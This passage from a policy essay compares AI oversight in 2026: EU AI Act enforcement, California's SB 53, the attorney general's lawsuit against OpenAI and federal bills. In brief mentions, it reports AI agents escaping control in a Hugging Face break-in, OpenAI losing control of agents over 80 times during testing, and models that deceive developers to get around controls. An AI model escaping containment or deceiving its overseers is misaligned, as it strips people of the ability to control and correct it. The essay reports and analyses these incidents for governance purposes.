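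Meta refused the European code but joined the American framework a year later, after the White House had publicly called on it to submit its models. An informal threat may have worked on Meta when a written one didn't. But the code is much more demanding than the American framework, since it covers copyright and documentation as well as safety. Meta could also legally refuse the code, since the Act gave it another way to comply.

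Signing the code also doesn't show that a company has become more careful. Mistral signed it, but by the summer of 2026 it hadn't published the safety framework it had promised at Seoul.

### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

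These powers are much closer to Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid than anything in the American arrangement. Under Article 93, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it orders a correction. If the developer offers to fix a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and declare the matter closed. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic contained no such conditional promise.

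European legislators delayed parts of the Act before they took effect. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The powers over general-purpose models started on time. But the delay shows that threats written into law can weaken too. A company that spent heavily to meet the original deadline may put less effort into meeting the next one.

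Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. He describes supervision until then as very cooperative. Developers of the most advanced models got extra questions about their safety duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. By early December, there were no reports of a fine or a restricted model.

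The office may not have enough people to check the answers properly. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If Mills's figure is right, that is about one person for each company that received a request. The office has opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints from the public and companies that build on others' models. These could help a small staff a good deal by raising the chance that someone exposes a problem a developer has hidden.

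An early test of disclosure went badly. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. OpenAI had signed the code a year earlier. But the break-in happened in July, just before the Commission gained the power to punish anyone for not disclosing, so it is weak evidence of how developers will behave now.

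Europe's experience so far moderately supports the view that a credible threat makes voluntary commitments work, at least in getting companies to sign up. Most leading Western developers signed a demanding code because a binding law stood behind it. Europe's experience also lends some support to critics of unwritten threats, since regulators have moved in steps that companies could foresee. There is no evidence yet that safety has improved as a result.

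### California makes companies write their own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and risks from using a model inside the company. The law doesn't specify how strict the company must be on any of them.

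*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they need to write better laws later. Developers design their own safeguards because they have most of the expertise, and the state then checks their claims about those safeguards.

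The report's authors and advisers know the subject well, but some now have a stake in it. One co-author has since joined the California office that receives incident reports under the law, another has joined Anthropic, and the adviser Dean Ball has joined OpenAI.

So far California has trusted developers to comply far more than it has checked whether they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out before the law took effect that it had no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require anyone to audit whether they followed their frameworks. The Carnegie report, published after ten months of experience, still lists a stronger evaluation system among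 California's needs.

California officials said the Hugging Face break-in, the year's most serious known incident, did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most of the definition requires a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

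Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but in August asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This is some evidence against the sceptics, who would expect a company to welcome a weak rule that let it off. But OpenAI was under investigation or about to be, so it had good reason to appear cooperative.

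### Why a duty to keep promises can shrink them

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own promises, so the safest response may be to promise less. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to promise to pause training after a sufficiently bad test result, which has a 10% chance of occurring. A firm promise would earn the developer goodwill worth 10, and a vague promise to "consider" pausing would earn 6. After a bad result, pausing would cost 200, while breaking a firm promise would cost 20 in lost reputation, so the developer would break it. Without a legal penalty, the firm promise is worth 10 − (10% × 20) = 8 on average, so the developer prefers it to the vague one.

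Suppose a law adds 60 in fines, legal fees and bad publicity for breaking a promise. The firm promise is then worth only 10 − 8 = 2, and the developer switches to the vague one. A larger penalty doesn't help. If the law adds 500, the developer would pause, but the expected cost of pausing is 20, which is more than the promise is worth, so it doesn't make the promise.

The public loses little in this example, because the developer was never going to pause without a law. A vague promise may even be more honest. The loss is greater when a company would have kept its word nearly every time. For instance, it might have outsiders test nine models out of ten and then drop the promise because its lawyers worry about the tenth.

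Anthropic's conduct fits this account fairly well. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, while its better-known and more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the legal document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against such changes, but the timing supports her reading.

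In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the law can't fully explain why, since the pledge was in the voluntary policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgments. A legal penalty would add to that pressure, because a developer that must act once a model crosses a line has a reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it.

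Precise promises are the easiest to enforce, so companies take the most risk in making them. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding. SB 53 was not yet in force. Today the same release could give the attorney general a strong case, so a company lawyer would probably advise against publishing a numerical limit.

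Vague wording can give a company a good defence against a claim that it broke the law. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. It told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

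### When the legal document promises more

OpenAI's later conduct fits the theory less well. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes, which says the company will rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk. One of these is loss of control, which OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework doesn't assess, so the legal document promised more on that subject.

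OpenAI then seems not to have followed it. None of its three major releases between June and September came with the ratings, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The company assessed those models under the Preparedness Framework instead. It said that the newer document only explains how its practices match particular regulations, but the law requires the company to implement that document.

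If the Midas Project is right, the main problem here was weak enforcement. A fine of $1 million is tiny for OpenAI, while a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of up to $600 million. The European penalty also enforces duties that a company can't rewrite, whereas in California a company can legally weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu's comparison of framework revisions suggests that this requirement has not made companies' explanations clearer.

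California could reduce the incentive to promise less by setting minimum standards. Gallagher proposes the model used in financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for officials to know the best rules. They may both be right, since a standard could require every developer to test for loss of control and publish the result, but leave the choice of test to engineers.

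### California sues OpenAI under older laws

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. It doesn't cite SB 53, but Bonta could still bring it in indirectly, because a violation of another law can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

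California says that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about how well it had contained them. The state wants penalties and a court order to make OpenAI stop. OpenAI says the suit singles it out "over a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

Anthropic had a similar grievance in June, but OpenAI is in a much better legal position. It knows what the state accuses it of, it can demand evidence, and it can keep its products on the market while a judge decides. Even so, the case shows that a new statute provides only limited certainty, because a company that had carefully followed SB 53 could still be sued under a broad law written long before frontier AI existed.

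The suit could also make developers less candid. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint uses this admission against the company and cites its public assurances about secure test environments as evidence of deception. SB 53's ban on misleading statements has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but that exception doesn't cover claims under the older laws. A cautious lawyer at another company might now advise publishing fewer assurances and keeping fewer counts of incidents.

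Officials would reply that OpenAI was not very candid before they sued. They served a subpoena in late September, and the complaint says the company responded with public documents, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, a purely cooperative approach had already failed. The state has not said what credit, if any, it would have given for fuller answers.

California's record so far mostly supports the sceptics. Developers have published the required documents, but some of those documents promise little, and outsiders have accused OpenAI of ignoring its own. The record also gives some support to the view that threats work, because developers added many new commitments to their frameworks as the law approached. It gives less support to critics of unwritten threats, because the state relied on broader laws even though a written law was in force.

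### What Congress could write

Several bills and proposals would replace Washington's informal pressure with a federal law. They differ mainly in who could stop a model, and when:

- The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model after a warning from a licensed auditor.
- A framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would let the government block a deployment that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". It would also require testing, independent evaluation and regular risk reports, with fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.
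- Dario Amodei's plan of November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would let the government block risky training as well. It would put evaluators inside the leading companies and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next.
- A bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

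Amodei's plan is the only one of the four that clearly reaches the testing stage, when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal law that includes evaluations for severe risks, outside audits and a link to government purchasing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important duties depend on earlier steps that it doesn't mention. An auditor, for example, needs an agreed standard to audit against. If Congress passed the duties before those steps were taken, the result could be the same box-ticking that Responsible Care's auditors seem to have produced.

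None of these proposals had become law by early December, so they are evidence only of what companies say they want. Barmann, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both support a comprehensive bill before Congress. That counts somewhat against the claim that developers use voluntary review to avoid legislation. But the companies also have a commercial reason to want a single federal rule, because state laws differ. New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier AI laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives New York's deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

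A company's willingness to accept a federal law that leaves state AI safety laws in place is a better sign of sincerity. Anthropic partly meets this standard, since it says Congress should override those laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the one Anthropic has proposed.

### Whether such laws protect the largest companies

Axios reported that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Chilson and Thierer had voiced a similar suspicion about Anthropic in June.

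The June proposal seems at first to answer this objection, because it would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only to companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Few developers besides Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI would qualify, so small start-ups would be exempt. Amodei's waiting period would also burden the leading developer most and give its rivals time to catch up.

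The objection is stronger for a company that is growing towards the threshold. If compliance costs are $50 million a year, they are 10% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million but only 0.25% for one earning $20 billion. The leading companies already have large safety teams and long experience with government testers, and they would probably help write the technical standards. A power to block models would also be valuable to any company that could persuade officials to use it against a competitor.

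Informal pressure has the same weakness, probably in a worse form. In August the White House briefed a few large companies on rules it wouldn't show to anyone else. A smaller developer can at least read a statute, and can go to court if officials apply it unfairly. Congress could also phase in the costs as a company grows instead of imposing them all at one threshold.

### How quickly a law can respond

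Speed is the best argument for informal threats. The Commerce Department restricted Fable three days after its launch and lifted the controls 18 days later. Binding limits on European carmakers came eleven years after their voluntary agreement, and legislators revise AI laws slowly too. SB 53 defines a frontier model by a fixed amount of computing power. A state department must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the definition until the legislature updates it.

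Europe has partly solved this problem by keeping general duties in the Act and putting the technical detail in the code, which experts can revise without new legislation. But this arrangement loses some of the clarity that a written law is supposed to provide. Meta complained that the code added uncertainty.

A law can also provide for emergencies. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Such a law might let officials act on the day they learned of a flaw, but require them to give the developer written reasons within 48 hours and get a judge's approval to continue after two weeks. Under those rules, the government could have taken Fable offline just as quickly in June, but Anthropic would have known the reasons by Sunday evening, and officials would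 have had to defend them in court before the controls ended.
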